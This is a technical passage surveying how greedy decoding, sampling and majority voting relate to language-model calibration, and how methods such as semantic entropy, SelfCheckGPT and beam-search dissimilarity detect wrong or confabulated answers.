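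A majority vote also keeps the modal answer when it is wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that, as samples are added, the accuracy of voting converges to the share of questions whose modal answer is right. On hard problems, more samples can reinforce a wrong vote, according to *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026). *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on 150 questions and found that the vote was right 78.4% of the time, although the right answer appeared among the 16 samples 87.7% of the time.

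### Short answers and long ones

The evidence that greedy decoding finds the model's most probable answer comes mostly from tasks with short answers. Castel, Ram and colleagues (2021), in *How Optimal is Greedy Decoding for Extractive Question Answering?*, studied questions whose answer is a phrase in a given passage. A passage contains few enough phrases that a program can compute the probability of each one, so they could check whether greedy decoding had chosen the most probable.

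Their model, T5-large, has 800 million parameters. Before any training on the task, its greedy output matched the most probable phrase for 21% to 66% of questions, depending on the dataset. After full training, it matched for 88% to 94%. The earlier figures are low largely because much of the model's output didn't come from the passage. Dividing their match rate by the share of outputs that did come from the passage shows that those outputs were the most probable phrase 81% to 97% of the time, even before training. Castel and colleagues suggest that some of the mismatches after training were the same answer in a longer form, such as "the IRA" for "IRA".

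This is good evidence for answers of a few words, although the model is small and old, and the comparison is with the most probable phrase, not the modal answer. The chart questions on which greedy decoding did so well also tend to have short answers. Chen and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the non-numerical answers in ChartQA are single words, which leave few steps at which greedy decoding can go wrong.

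Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, looked for a better answer that greedy decoding had missed and didn't find one. They asked gpt-4o-mini when two trains would meet. Its greedy solution had a log-probability of −32.84, against −52.63 for a correct solution they wrote, so the greedy text was hundreds of millions of times as probable. But this is one puzzle, and the model had solved it correctly, so there was no better answer to find. The two probabilities also come from different prompts, because Ma and Liu had to show the model their solution and ask for a rewrite in order to measure it. They warn against reading much into the result and suspect that harder questions would show a gap.

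Wang and colleagues offer limited evidence that voting among sampled answers helps more when the reasoning is longer. With LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model, voting raised GSM8K accuracy from 17.1% to 27.7% when the reasoning was in sentences, but only from 5.0% to 6.5% when it consisted of bare equations. They attribute the smaller gain to the equations being much shorter, which leaves less room for the samples to differ. The model was also much worse at the task with equations, so length may not be the whole reason. A simple calculation also suggests that length matters. Even if the top token had a probability of 90% at every step, a greedy text of 100 tokens would have a total probability of about one in 38,000. Nearly all of the model's probability would be on other texts, so its most probable answer would depend on which answers those texts reached.

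It is still unclear how often this happens with current models on long answers, because measuring it directly would require greedy runs and large samples on the same questions. When it does happen, deterministic decoding hides the model's favoured answer as well as its uncertainty. In the 45/30/25 example, the reader at least sees the favoured answer, but in the X, Y, Z example, the reader sees X on every run and doesn't learn that the model would give Z in most samples.

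In such a case, the greedy answer is sometimes the better one. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer to the karate problem was right, but most of its samples were wrong, so a vote among them would probably have replaced it with a wrong answer.

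## How often is the modal answer wrong?

When a base model (one trained only to predict text) answers a question directly, its modal answer is wrong about as often as its share implies, so an answer with a 45% share is wrong about 55% of the time. Instruct models, which developers train further to follow instructions and earn high ratings or rewards, tend to be wrong more often than their answers' shares imply. Base models that reason step by step through math problems are wrong less often than the shares imply. The main evidence comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who compared share with accuracy in more than 650 experiments.

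### Comparing share with accuracy

The questions came from four open-ended sets: GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for language models). The models came mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each prompt included five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, after a chain of reasoning.

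For every question, they drew 50 responses at *T* = 1. They grouped the mathematics responses mostly by extracting the final number or expression. For the other questions, a second language model merged answers with the same meaning, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle".

A single question can't show whether a 70% share is too high, so the comparison needs many questions, up to 10,000 per dataset in this study. To calculate the calibration error, researchers sort the questions into narrow bands by share, find the gap between average share and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of questions in its band. For example, if 600 questions have a share of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, and another 400 have 90% for both, the gaps are 10 points and 0, and the calibration error is 6 points. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version of this measure, which has no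 sharp edges between bands.

Fifty samples give only a rough estimate for any one question. If the true split among answers A, B and C is 45/30/25, the measured share of A will typically be off by about 7 points, and B or C will outnumber A in roughly one batch in ten. Averaging over thousands of questions removes most of this error, but when the split is close, picking the largest group after sampling still slightly inflates its measured share.

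### What the experiments found

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Size made no visible difference, even below a billion parameters. The table gives calibration errors on OpenMathInstruct, in percentage points, for three Qwen3 models.

| Model | Base, phrase | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Instruct, phrase | Instruct, sentence | Instruct, reasoning |
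| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.8 | 1.7 | 23.0 | 94.1 | 49.0 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 | 3.1 | 20.3 | 94.7 | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.0 | 2.4 | 20.2 | 95.1 | 50.4 | 15.4 |

The base models could have a calibration error of 2 or 3 points and still be bad at competition mathematics. When a model can't solve a problem in one phrase, its guesses may scatter. The most common guess then has a small share of the total and is rarely right, so the model can still be calibrated.

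The instruct models were mostly overconfident: the modal answer's share was higher than its accuracy. In the sentence style, the gap was about 50 points. The gaps of 94 or 95 points for short phrases are harder to believe. The gap can't exceed 100 points minus the accuracy, so these models would have to be right on at most 6% of the problems while giving the same answer to a given problem almost every time. Nakkiran and colleagues discarded mathematics responses that ran too long, and they mention that Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning when asked for a single word. Problems extracting the short answers may therefore explain part of these gaps.

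A comparison within one family gives a better idea of which kind of further training harms calibration. The base model, Mistral-7B, was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version given supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict example responses token by token. A version that also went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs, was significantly miscalibrated.

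Reasoning had the opposite effect in base models. On both mathematics sets they were underconfident, meaning the most common answer was right more often than its share of the samples implied. On GSM8K it was almost always right, even with only a weak plurality. If the 45/30/25 split came from such a model, A would nearly always be correct, and the other 55% of the samples would mostly come from slips in the working. This is why voting can help so much, since on such questions it would raise accuracy from 45% to nearly 100%.

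Reasoning also reduced the error of the Qwen3 instruct models from about 50 points to between 10 and 15. Instruct models that reasoned were still overconfident on OpenMathInstruct but were underconfident on GSM8K. Reasoning may raise the modal answer's accuracy more than its share, which would explain all of these results. A calibrated base model would then become underconfident, and an overconfident instruct model would move closer to calibration or become underconfident.

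### Why predicting text might produce calibration

A base model is trained only to give more probability to the text that actually comes next. The penalty for each text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This training doesn't explicitly teach the model to give each answer as often as that answer is right, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model could lower its penalty with a simple correction.

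Take a group of questions on which the modal answer has a share of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. The part of the average penalty that depends on this share is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

If the model lowered the share to 60%, the same expression would be

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673$$

The correction multiplies the probability of every string that expresses the modal answer by 9/14, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1 again. It requires knowing only that a 70% share has been too high on questions of this kind, not which answers are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no correction of this type, based on the modal answer's share, would lower its average penalty. A more general version covers nearly calibrated models.

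The theorem doesn't show whether training finds these corrections. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds the ones that are easy to learn, because it should not miss easy improvements. They can't prove this for real language models, but an earlier theorem about simpler cases supports it. Ordinary engineering practice also makes it plausible, because developers of language models watch the penalty on text held back from training and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training past that point because they care about the number of mistakes, and their networks are sometimes severely overconfident.

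A correction to whole answers must also work one token at a time. In the earlier example, the model reaches Z 20% of the time after the first token a, 90% of the time after b and 80% of the time after c. Suppose it ought to halve the probability of every text that ends in Z. It then has to change the first token as well, and the new probability of a token *t* is

$$p'(t) \;\propto\; p(t)\,\bigl[\,1 - 0.5\,g(t)\,\bigr]$$

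where *g*(*t*) is the chance of ending at Z after that token. The probability of a rises from 40% to 51%, that of b falls from 35% to 27%, and that of c falls from 25% to 21%. Together with similar changes to the second token, this lowers the share of Z from 59.5% to 42%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make such changes if it had the values of *g*. Their proof doesn't show that a network can compute those values or that training would teach it to.

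This last condition explains the results for reasoning. When a model answers "What is the capital of France?", the network can plausibly compute from the question alone how often its response will mean "Paris", whatever the wording. Before a long calculation, it usually can't compute how often it will arrive at each possible answer, because if it could, the calculation would be unnecessary.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on five Qwen2.5 base models, each with three response styles, for 15 cases in total. In each case, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a GSM8K question alone. The model was well calibrated where the add-on came close to that distribution. The add-on did badly, and calibration was worse, in the reasoning cases and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The test covers one dataset and one model family,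 and it shows only a correlation. The prediction was still a demanding one, because the add-on never uses the correct answers.

The argument depends on the logarithmic penalty, which is large when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that turns out to be right. A plain reward for correctness has no such penalty. If a calibrated model earns a point for each correct answer, it scores more by always giving A than by splitting its answers 45/30/25, just as greedy decoding beats a random draw. Reward training can therefore push the model's distribution towards the single answer that greedy decoding would print. Sampling at *T* = 1 may then show little spread, even on questions that the model often gets wrong.

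The argument for base models covers only the modal answer's share, so another answer, such as B, may not be right 30% of the time when its share is 30%. The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the training text and that the text usually gives the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions.

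### From SimpleQA to newer models

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI made an earlier comparison of share and accuracy in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one indisputable answer each, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. They asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times at *T* = 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, accuracy and frequency were roughly equal. GPT-4o was less well calibrated, and the smaller versions of both models were less well calibrated than the larger ones.

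The test's writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was not correct, which makes those models look more overconfident than they would on questions chosen without regard to their mistakes. But Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching strings rather than meanings, which can make a model look less overconfident by splitting one answer into several and lowering its measured share.

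Nakkiran and colleagues found that size doesn't matter for calibration in base models. The better calibration of the larger models here doesn't contradict that, because OpenAI had trained all four models further. If a model gives nearly every modal answer a share close to 100%, its calibration error is about equal to its error rate, so a more accurate model automatically scores better. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 9%. Among the overconfident models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, accuracy had little relation to calibration beyond this effect.

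In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) repeated the comparison on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question at *T* = 1, for a total of 265,000. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The first two rows of the table use one set of questions, and the last two use another.

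| Model | GPQA: average share / accuracy | GPQA: wrong when share is at least 80% | AIME: average share / accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 80% / 52% | 39% | 58% / 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with reasoning | 79% / 58% | 28% | 61% / 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 82% / 52% | 36% | 46% / 24% |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 89% / 48% | 48% | 46% / 17% |

On the science questions, the largest model repeated its answers more than the other models did but was no more accurate. Its modal answer made up at least 80% of its responses in 77% of cases, and 48% of those modal answers were wrong. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini became more accurate, but the average share of its modal answer hardly changed. The Qwen3 instruct models showed the same pattern.

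On the science questions, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the modal answer, yet that answer was wrong 52% of the time. Even a reader who saw all 50 samples would usually see near-agreement, so switching from greedy decoding to sampling at *T* = 1 wouldn't reveal most of the error.

The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the GPQA comparison with fixed versions and one prompt. On 48 questions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were each right 48% of the time, and their average shares were again 89% and 82%. Ding then shuffled the answer options and found that part of this agreement depended on their position. On AIME, which isn't multiple choice, GPT-4.1's average share was still 29 points above its accuracy. An exploratory check found a similar pattern in three Claude models, the most recent being Opus 4.7.

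In all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, modal answers with a higher share were still more likely to be right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. (A correlation of 1 would mean that share put the questions in perfect order, and 0 that it was no guide.) The correlations were weakest on GPQA, at about 0.2 for both GPT-4.1 and the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano.

Results also vary by model and task. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the share of samples giving the most common answer tracks accuracy across 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, but cautions that this share is not a probability of being correct. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* found that a higher share does not always mean higher accuracy when small models face hard science problems. In the band of questions with the most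 agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6% of the time for a Llama model. The Llama model's most common answer was right more often in its band with the least agreement.

Training by reward may not be the only cause of confident errors in reasoning models. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning and concluded that reasoning concentrates errors. A difference in training can't explain this result, because each model had the same weights in both modes. In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer, so the share of samples that agree gives no warning of the error.

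### Is the spread a degree of belief?

When a person says they are 70% sure, we usually take them to be reporting a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether researchers are entitled to attribute credences to models. They consider a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials. Researchers commonly infer from such a result that the model is about 95% confident in that answer.

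The model may not have a credence at all. Keeling and Street think that when researchers attribute credences to language models, they literally mean the same kind of state that helps to explain human behaviour. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have such states, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Small networks trained on a model's internal activity can classify statements as true or false with better than chance accuracy. This shows that the activity contains information about truth, but not that the model holds a belief with a particular strength.

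Even if a model had a credence, sampled answers might not reveal it, because their frequencies depend on the user's settings. In the running example, A makes up 45% of sampled answers at *T* = 1 and 84% at *T* = 0.2, and the model can't have both degrees of belief in A at once. Like Aboulalaâ, Keeling and Street treat *T* = 1 as the principled choice, provided that no tokens are excluded from the draw. But they see no established mechanism that would make the frequencies of sampled answers reliably reflect a credence.

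Adding up the probabilities of equivalent wordings doesn't fully solve the problem either. "Yes" and "sure" can be grouped together, but "probably" is harder to place because the word itself expresses a degree of confidence, separate from the probability that the model produces it. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Nakkiran and colleagues avoid the question by telling the second model to keep only the core answer, so a hedged "Paris" would presumably count the same as a plain one.

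A model can also give different probabilities after two phrasings of the same question, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight ...", although a person's belief should be the same for both. This is a serious problem for treating the share as a belief, but a smaller one for using it to estimate errors. Two phrasings could produce different shares for one question and both match accuracy over thousands of questions, just as two weather forecasters can give different chances of rain for tomorrow and both be calibrated over a year.

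That suggests a reply to Keeling and Street, much of which they state themselves. They grant that a calibrated probability is enough for deciding how much weight to give an answer, whether or not a credence lies behind it. But they reject this as an account of what researchers usually mean, because many researchers want models to be honest about their internal states, and a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. The mechanism Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a year later doesn't address that concern, because it connects the share to how often the answer is true without describing a mental state in between.

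Someone deciding whether to rely on a printed answer needs to know how likely it is to be right. If a model's spread over possible answers predicts its error rate, the spread can serve as a measure of confidence, and it is reasonable in that sense to call it uncertainty. But the spread also has to vary from question to question. A model whose modal answer had a 60% share on every question, and was right on 60% of them, would be perfectly calibrated, but its shares would give no reason to trust one answer more than another.

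GPT-4.1 is overconfident on the science questions. When its modal answer has a share of 80% or more, that answer is right about 52% of the time. Anyone with a set of marked questions could correct for this by treating all such shares as a 52% chance of being right. The average would then be accurate, but 77% of the cases would get the same estimate, so it wouldn't help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones among them.

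## What does disagreement between samples reveal?

How often GPT-4.1 gave a particular answer to a science question was little help in telling whether that answer was right. For other models and tasks, samples disagree noticeably more when the answer is wrong, and researchers have used this difference to build error detectors. These detectors sample several answers to the same question at a temperature above zero and measure how much they differ. A common measure is semantic entropy, introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023).

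### From ten answers to one number

Suppose a user asks a model what year a bridge opened, and we draw ten samples. The wording varies, but six give 1931, three give 1932 and one gives 1929.

Next, a program groups the samples by meaning. It puts two answers together if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. "It opened in 1931" and "1931 was the year it opened" pass this test. The program reads each answer together with the question, because "1931" is not a claim by itself. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

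The share of each group is then its number of samples divided by ten, and the entropy of these shares is the semantic entropy:

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

If greedy decoding gives 1931, ten greedy runs would all give 1931. The entropy of those answers would be zero, and the other two years would not appear.

Without the grouping, ten different wordings of 1931 would have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the same as ten different years.

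Someone with access to the model's token probabilities can add those up within each group instead of counting samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that counting worked about as well, so the method also works with services that return only text. They also changed the last step of the calculation. The 2023 version averaged −ln(share) over the groups with equal weight. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that gives 1.34, more than the maximum entropy of three groups (ln 3, or 1.10). The 2024 version weights each group by its share, as in the formula above.

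### How well it finds wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of base models with up to 30 billion parameters. They drew ten answers to each of about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 from CoQA, which supplies a passage that contains the answer. The largest model got 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions right. On TriviaQA, its ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different answers when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27.

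They scored the method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, while counting the different answers scored 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA. So the number of different answers gave most of the information on TriviaQA, and the sizes of the groups added a good deal on CoQA. An answer counted as right if its words overlapped modestly with the reference answer, which is a loose standard, but the results held up under stricter ones.

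Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test on six instruct models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, school arithmetic and questions from real Google searches. They left out the supporting passages that some of the datasets provide, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question, they took one answer at a temperature of 0.1, close to greedy decoding, and used GPT-4 to mark it. They then computed semantic entropy from ten more samples at *T* = 1.

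Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the network's internal activity. Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

With an AUROC of 0.79, the detector still orders about one pair in five incorrectly (counting ties as half). Some of these errors are unavoidable. If a model is calibrated, answers with a 90% share are wrong one time in ten, and we couldn't identify which ones even by measuring the spread exactly.

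Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed could change them. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might answer KRAS G12C, the correct protein mutation, in some samples and KRAS G12D in others. If a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, semantic entropy is zero. Their AUROC also counts these mistakes, so it understates how well the method detects confabulations.

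### Checking the answer on the screen

Semantic entropy is calculated from all the sampled answers to a question, so it doesn't depend on which answer the user sees. With the 6/3/1 split, it is 0.90 nats whether the user sees 1931 or 1929. This matters when greedy decoding doesn't produce the most common sampled answer, as happened with X, Y and Z.

A method that starts from the printed text avoids this problem. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, generate one response at temperature zero and 20 more at *T* = 1, then compare each sentence of the first response with each of the 20. In one version, a model like DeBERTa estimates the probability that a sampled passage *S*ₙ contradicts the sentence *r*, and the sentence's score is the average:

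$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{n=1}^{20} P(\text{contradiction} \mid r, S_n)$$

If each sample in the bridge example either agrees with the printed answer or clearly contradicts it, a printed answer of 1931 would score 0.4, 1932 would score 0.7, and 1929 would score 0.9.

In another version, a language model checks whether each sampled passage supports the sentence, and the score is the fraction of "no" replies. This counts omissions as disagreement. If a biography mentions a prize and most of the sampled biographies leave it out, the sentence about the prize gets a high score even though no sample denies it.

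Manakul and colleagues tested five ways of comparing samples on 238 biographical passages written by GPT-3. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found that 73% contained something false. They measured how well each method ranked the false sentences first, on a scale where a random order scores 73 and a perfect order scores 100. Ranking by the probabilities of the printed tokens scored 83, and they report that comparing samples did considerably better. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, includes a similar check that needs less computation and scores a response by how common its words are across the samples.

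Farquhar and colleagues also adapted semantic entropy to biographies. They had a language model break each biography into separate claims and, for each one, write six questions it might answer. They used questions because when they regenerated a sentence, one sample would describe the person's family and the next their profession. GPT-4 answered every question three times. For each question, they computed the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results over the six questions.

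For 21 little-known people, this produced 150 claims, of which 45 were false. The method ranked them better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The main source of error was the questions, which sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim. The method also needed a special rule for refusals. Three replies of "unknown" agree perfectly and would have an entropy of zero, so the method set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers were refusals.

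### What ten samples can miss

A model can give the same answer in ten samples without putting all its probability on that answer. If an answer has probability *p*, the probability that *K* independent samples all give it is *p* to the power *K*.

| Share of the modal answer | Chance that all ten samples give it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing another answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 3% | 9 |
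| 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 95% | 60% | 59 |
| 99% | 90% | 299 |

If a model's most likely answer has a 70% probability, ten samples will almost always include a different answer. At 90%, all ten will match about a third of the time. Suppose a calibrated model gives its most likely answer a 90% probability on each of 1,000 questions. That answer will be wrong on about 100 of them, and for about 35 of those 100, all ten samples will match and semantic entropy will be zero.

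If the share were below 74%, ten samples would all match less than 5% of the time. Ten matching samples are therefore good evidence that the share is above 74%, but weak evidence that it is much higher. With 50 matching samples, that threshold rises to 94%.

Small samples also underestimate entropy on average, because they often miss rare answers. For the 45/30/25 split, the true entropy is 1.07 nats, but ten samples give about 0.96 on average. This matters little when ranking questions by doubt, since most of the estimates are too low. It matters more when the model strongly favors one answer, because the detector can give the same score of zero whether that answer's share is 90% or 99.9%.

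### Searching instead of sampling

Random samples of short answers contain many repeats. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) sampled Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, ten times on each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. When the answers were two to four tokens long, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. Repeats help someone who has to estimate each answer's probability by counting, but someone with access to the token probabilities can calculate a string's exact probability the first time it appears and learns nothing from seeing it again.

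They replaced the samples with beam search, which can return the ten most probable texts it finds. Wang and colleagues had used it to choose an answer, but here it only lists the alternatives to an answer that greedy decoding has already chosen. Fadeeva and colleagues score the printed answer *y* by how much it differs from the listed texts *b*ᵢ:

$$U(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,\bigl[1 - s(b_i, y)\bigr], \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i)}{\sum_j p(b_j)}$$

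Here *s* measures similarity in meaning on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights *w*ᵢ make probable texts count more than improbable ones. This score is called dissimilarity. The sampling version uses ten random samples with equal weights.

In one of their examples, the question was what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier. Greedy decoding gave "breasts cancer". The ten random samples included "cancer" four times and "breast cancer" three times, but never "tuberculosis". Beam search ranked "tuberculosis" second, with a probability of 15.4%. Ten samples would miss a text with that probability about 19% of the time. With beam search, the dissimilarity score rose from 0.33 to 0.53. Ferrier did die of breast cancer, so the fuller list of alternatives made an answer that was right apart from its spelling look more doubtful. It would take many questions to judge whether the fuller list helps overall.

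Beam search has an error of its own, because it ignores every text outside the list. In the Ferrier example, the ten texts hold only 64% of the probability. If the list holds a fraction *m*, the error is at most 1 − *m*. The typical error of ten random samples is at most 1/(2√10), or 0.158, for a score between 0 and 1. Fadeeva and colleagues use these two limits to prove that beam search has the smaller expected squared error when

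$$m > 1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.842$$

Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions met this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and beam search also did better overall in the experiments.

These covered six datasets of short answers, including two of multiple-choice questions. The score in the table is the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system discards the ones rated most uncertain. Discarding answers at random scores 0, and discarding the worst answers first scores 1.

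| Model | Semantic entropy, sampled | Dissimilarity, sampled | Dissimilarity, beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.414 | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.401 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.319 | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 0.293 | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruct | 0.299 | 0.327 | 0.355 |

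Beam search improved dissimilarity for every model, though some gains were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The gap between dissimilarity and semantic entropy was larger for the base models. Fadeeva and colleagues say this is because semantic entropy does not depend on which answer the user sees.

Samples from base models disagree more than samples from instruct models, with an average dissimilarity of 0.54 for the three base models and 0.30 for the three instruct models. This fits the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that instruct models tend to be overconfident, which leaves less disagreement between samples to indicate uncertainty.

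Semantic entropy did worse here than in the earlier studies. For all three base models, it ranked answers worse than the average token entropy of a single response did. The answers were at most 20 tokens long, so there was less variation in wording for the grouping to remove. Fadeeva and colleagues also computed semantic entropy with the older formula, which gives every group equal weight. When they switched to beam search, the score for the Gemma base model rose from 0.401 to 0.472, but they switched to the share-weighted formula at the same time, so beam search may not explain the whole increase.

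Beam search loses its advantage for answers of about seven tokens or more, and it needs access to token probabilities, which some services don't provide. Three to five candidates were enough to reach a high score on TriviaQA. With one candidate, beam search is the same as greedy decoding, so the method compares the greedy answer with itself and the score is nearly zero.

Deterministic decoding can also show the spread. Beam search, for example, would list the same ten texts for Ferrier on every run, including tuberculosis.

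The benefit of beam search comes from comparing its candidates. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) used only the token probabilities of the one text beam search returned, and for some models these were a worse guide to errors than those from greedy decoding. Another alternative to random samples is to deliberately generate answers that differ in meaning. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) did this and also beat earlier methods on several sets of questions.

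### Which temperature to sample at

Sampling at a low temperature hides disagreement much as greedy decoding does. In the 45/30/25 example, ten samples at *T* = 1 would all be A about once in 3,000 tries. At *T* = 0.2, where A's share is 84%, this would happen 18% of the time. But a high temperature adds mistakes that have little to do with the question, as in the chart example, where one sampled answer to a question about a number was "Yes".

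Kuhn and colleagues found the best AUROC on TriviaQA at *T* = 0.5, which balanced the accuracy of the samples against their variety. Farquhar and colleagues used *T* = 1 and didn't find the method particularly sensitive to the details. But they excluded the least probable tokens, which removes some of the nonsense that plain sampling at *T* = 1 can produce. Their samples therefore came from a trimmed version of the answer distribution.

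Fadeeva and colleagues tested sampled dissimilarity at six temperatures. For the Gemma base model on TriviaQA, the score was 0.703 at *T* = 0.7, 0.742 at *T* = 1 and 0.680 at *T* = 1.7. They reweighted the samples to undo the effect of temperature on each text's probability, so temperature in this test mainly affected which answers were sampled. On CoQA, the same measure did best at *T* = 0.9, only slightly better than at *T* = 1.

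These results conflict less than they might seem to, because AUROC and the prediction–rejection ratio depend only on how the questions are ranked by uncertainty, and that ranking can still be right when the distribution is sharpened. Users can't decode greedily from the recent commercial models that fix the temperature at 1, but they can still sample repeatedly in this way.

### Mistakes in grouping

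Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that their grouping was right for 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. A grouping mistake can raise or lower the entropy. If the program splits the six answers of 1931 into two groups of three, the semantic entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.31, and if it instead merges the 1931 and 1932 answers, the entropy falls to 0.33.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a wrong split. Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1 October 1998" in two samples and "1998" in another. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the two-way test put the answers in separate groups and the detector treated a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

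For the biographies, they used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would fix the BSkyB example, but "1998" would then match both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", which contradict each other. The program compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group, so the grouping can depend on which answer came first.

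Grouping by meaning is unnecessary when the answers are numbers or letters. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) extracted the final answer from each of five samples at *T* = 0.7 and computed the entropy of the exact answers. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts, and AUROCs ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Sonnet. They report that this method did as well as semantic entropy, but the comparison shows little because their version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match.

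Their overall figures also look better than they should because they include 30 prompts that set a formal requirement, such as a sentence without digits. For these prompts, the program sorted the samples into those that met the requirement and those that didn't, and the AUROC was 0.96. But a system that can already check whether an output is correct doesn't need disagreement as a warning. The AUROC was 0.68 on the school mathematics questions and 0.66 on the multiple-choice questions, where that check isn't available in advance.

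### The cost

Ten samples plus the printed answer take roughly eleven times as much generation as the answer alone. Grouping the samples adds little computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the program compares each new answer with only one member of each group, so a 6/3/1 split takes 12 to 22 comparisons, depending on the order. DeBERTa is also small, and Kuhn and colleagues say that one comparison takes less time than generating a single token with the main model.

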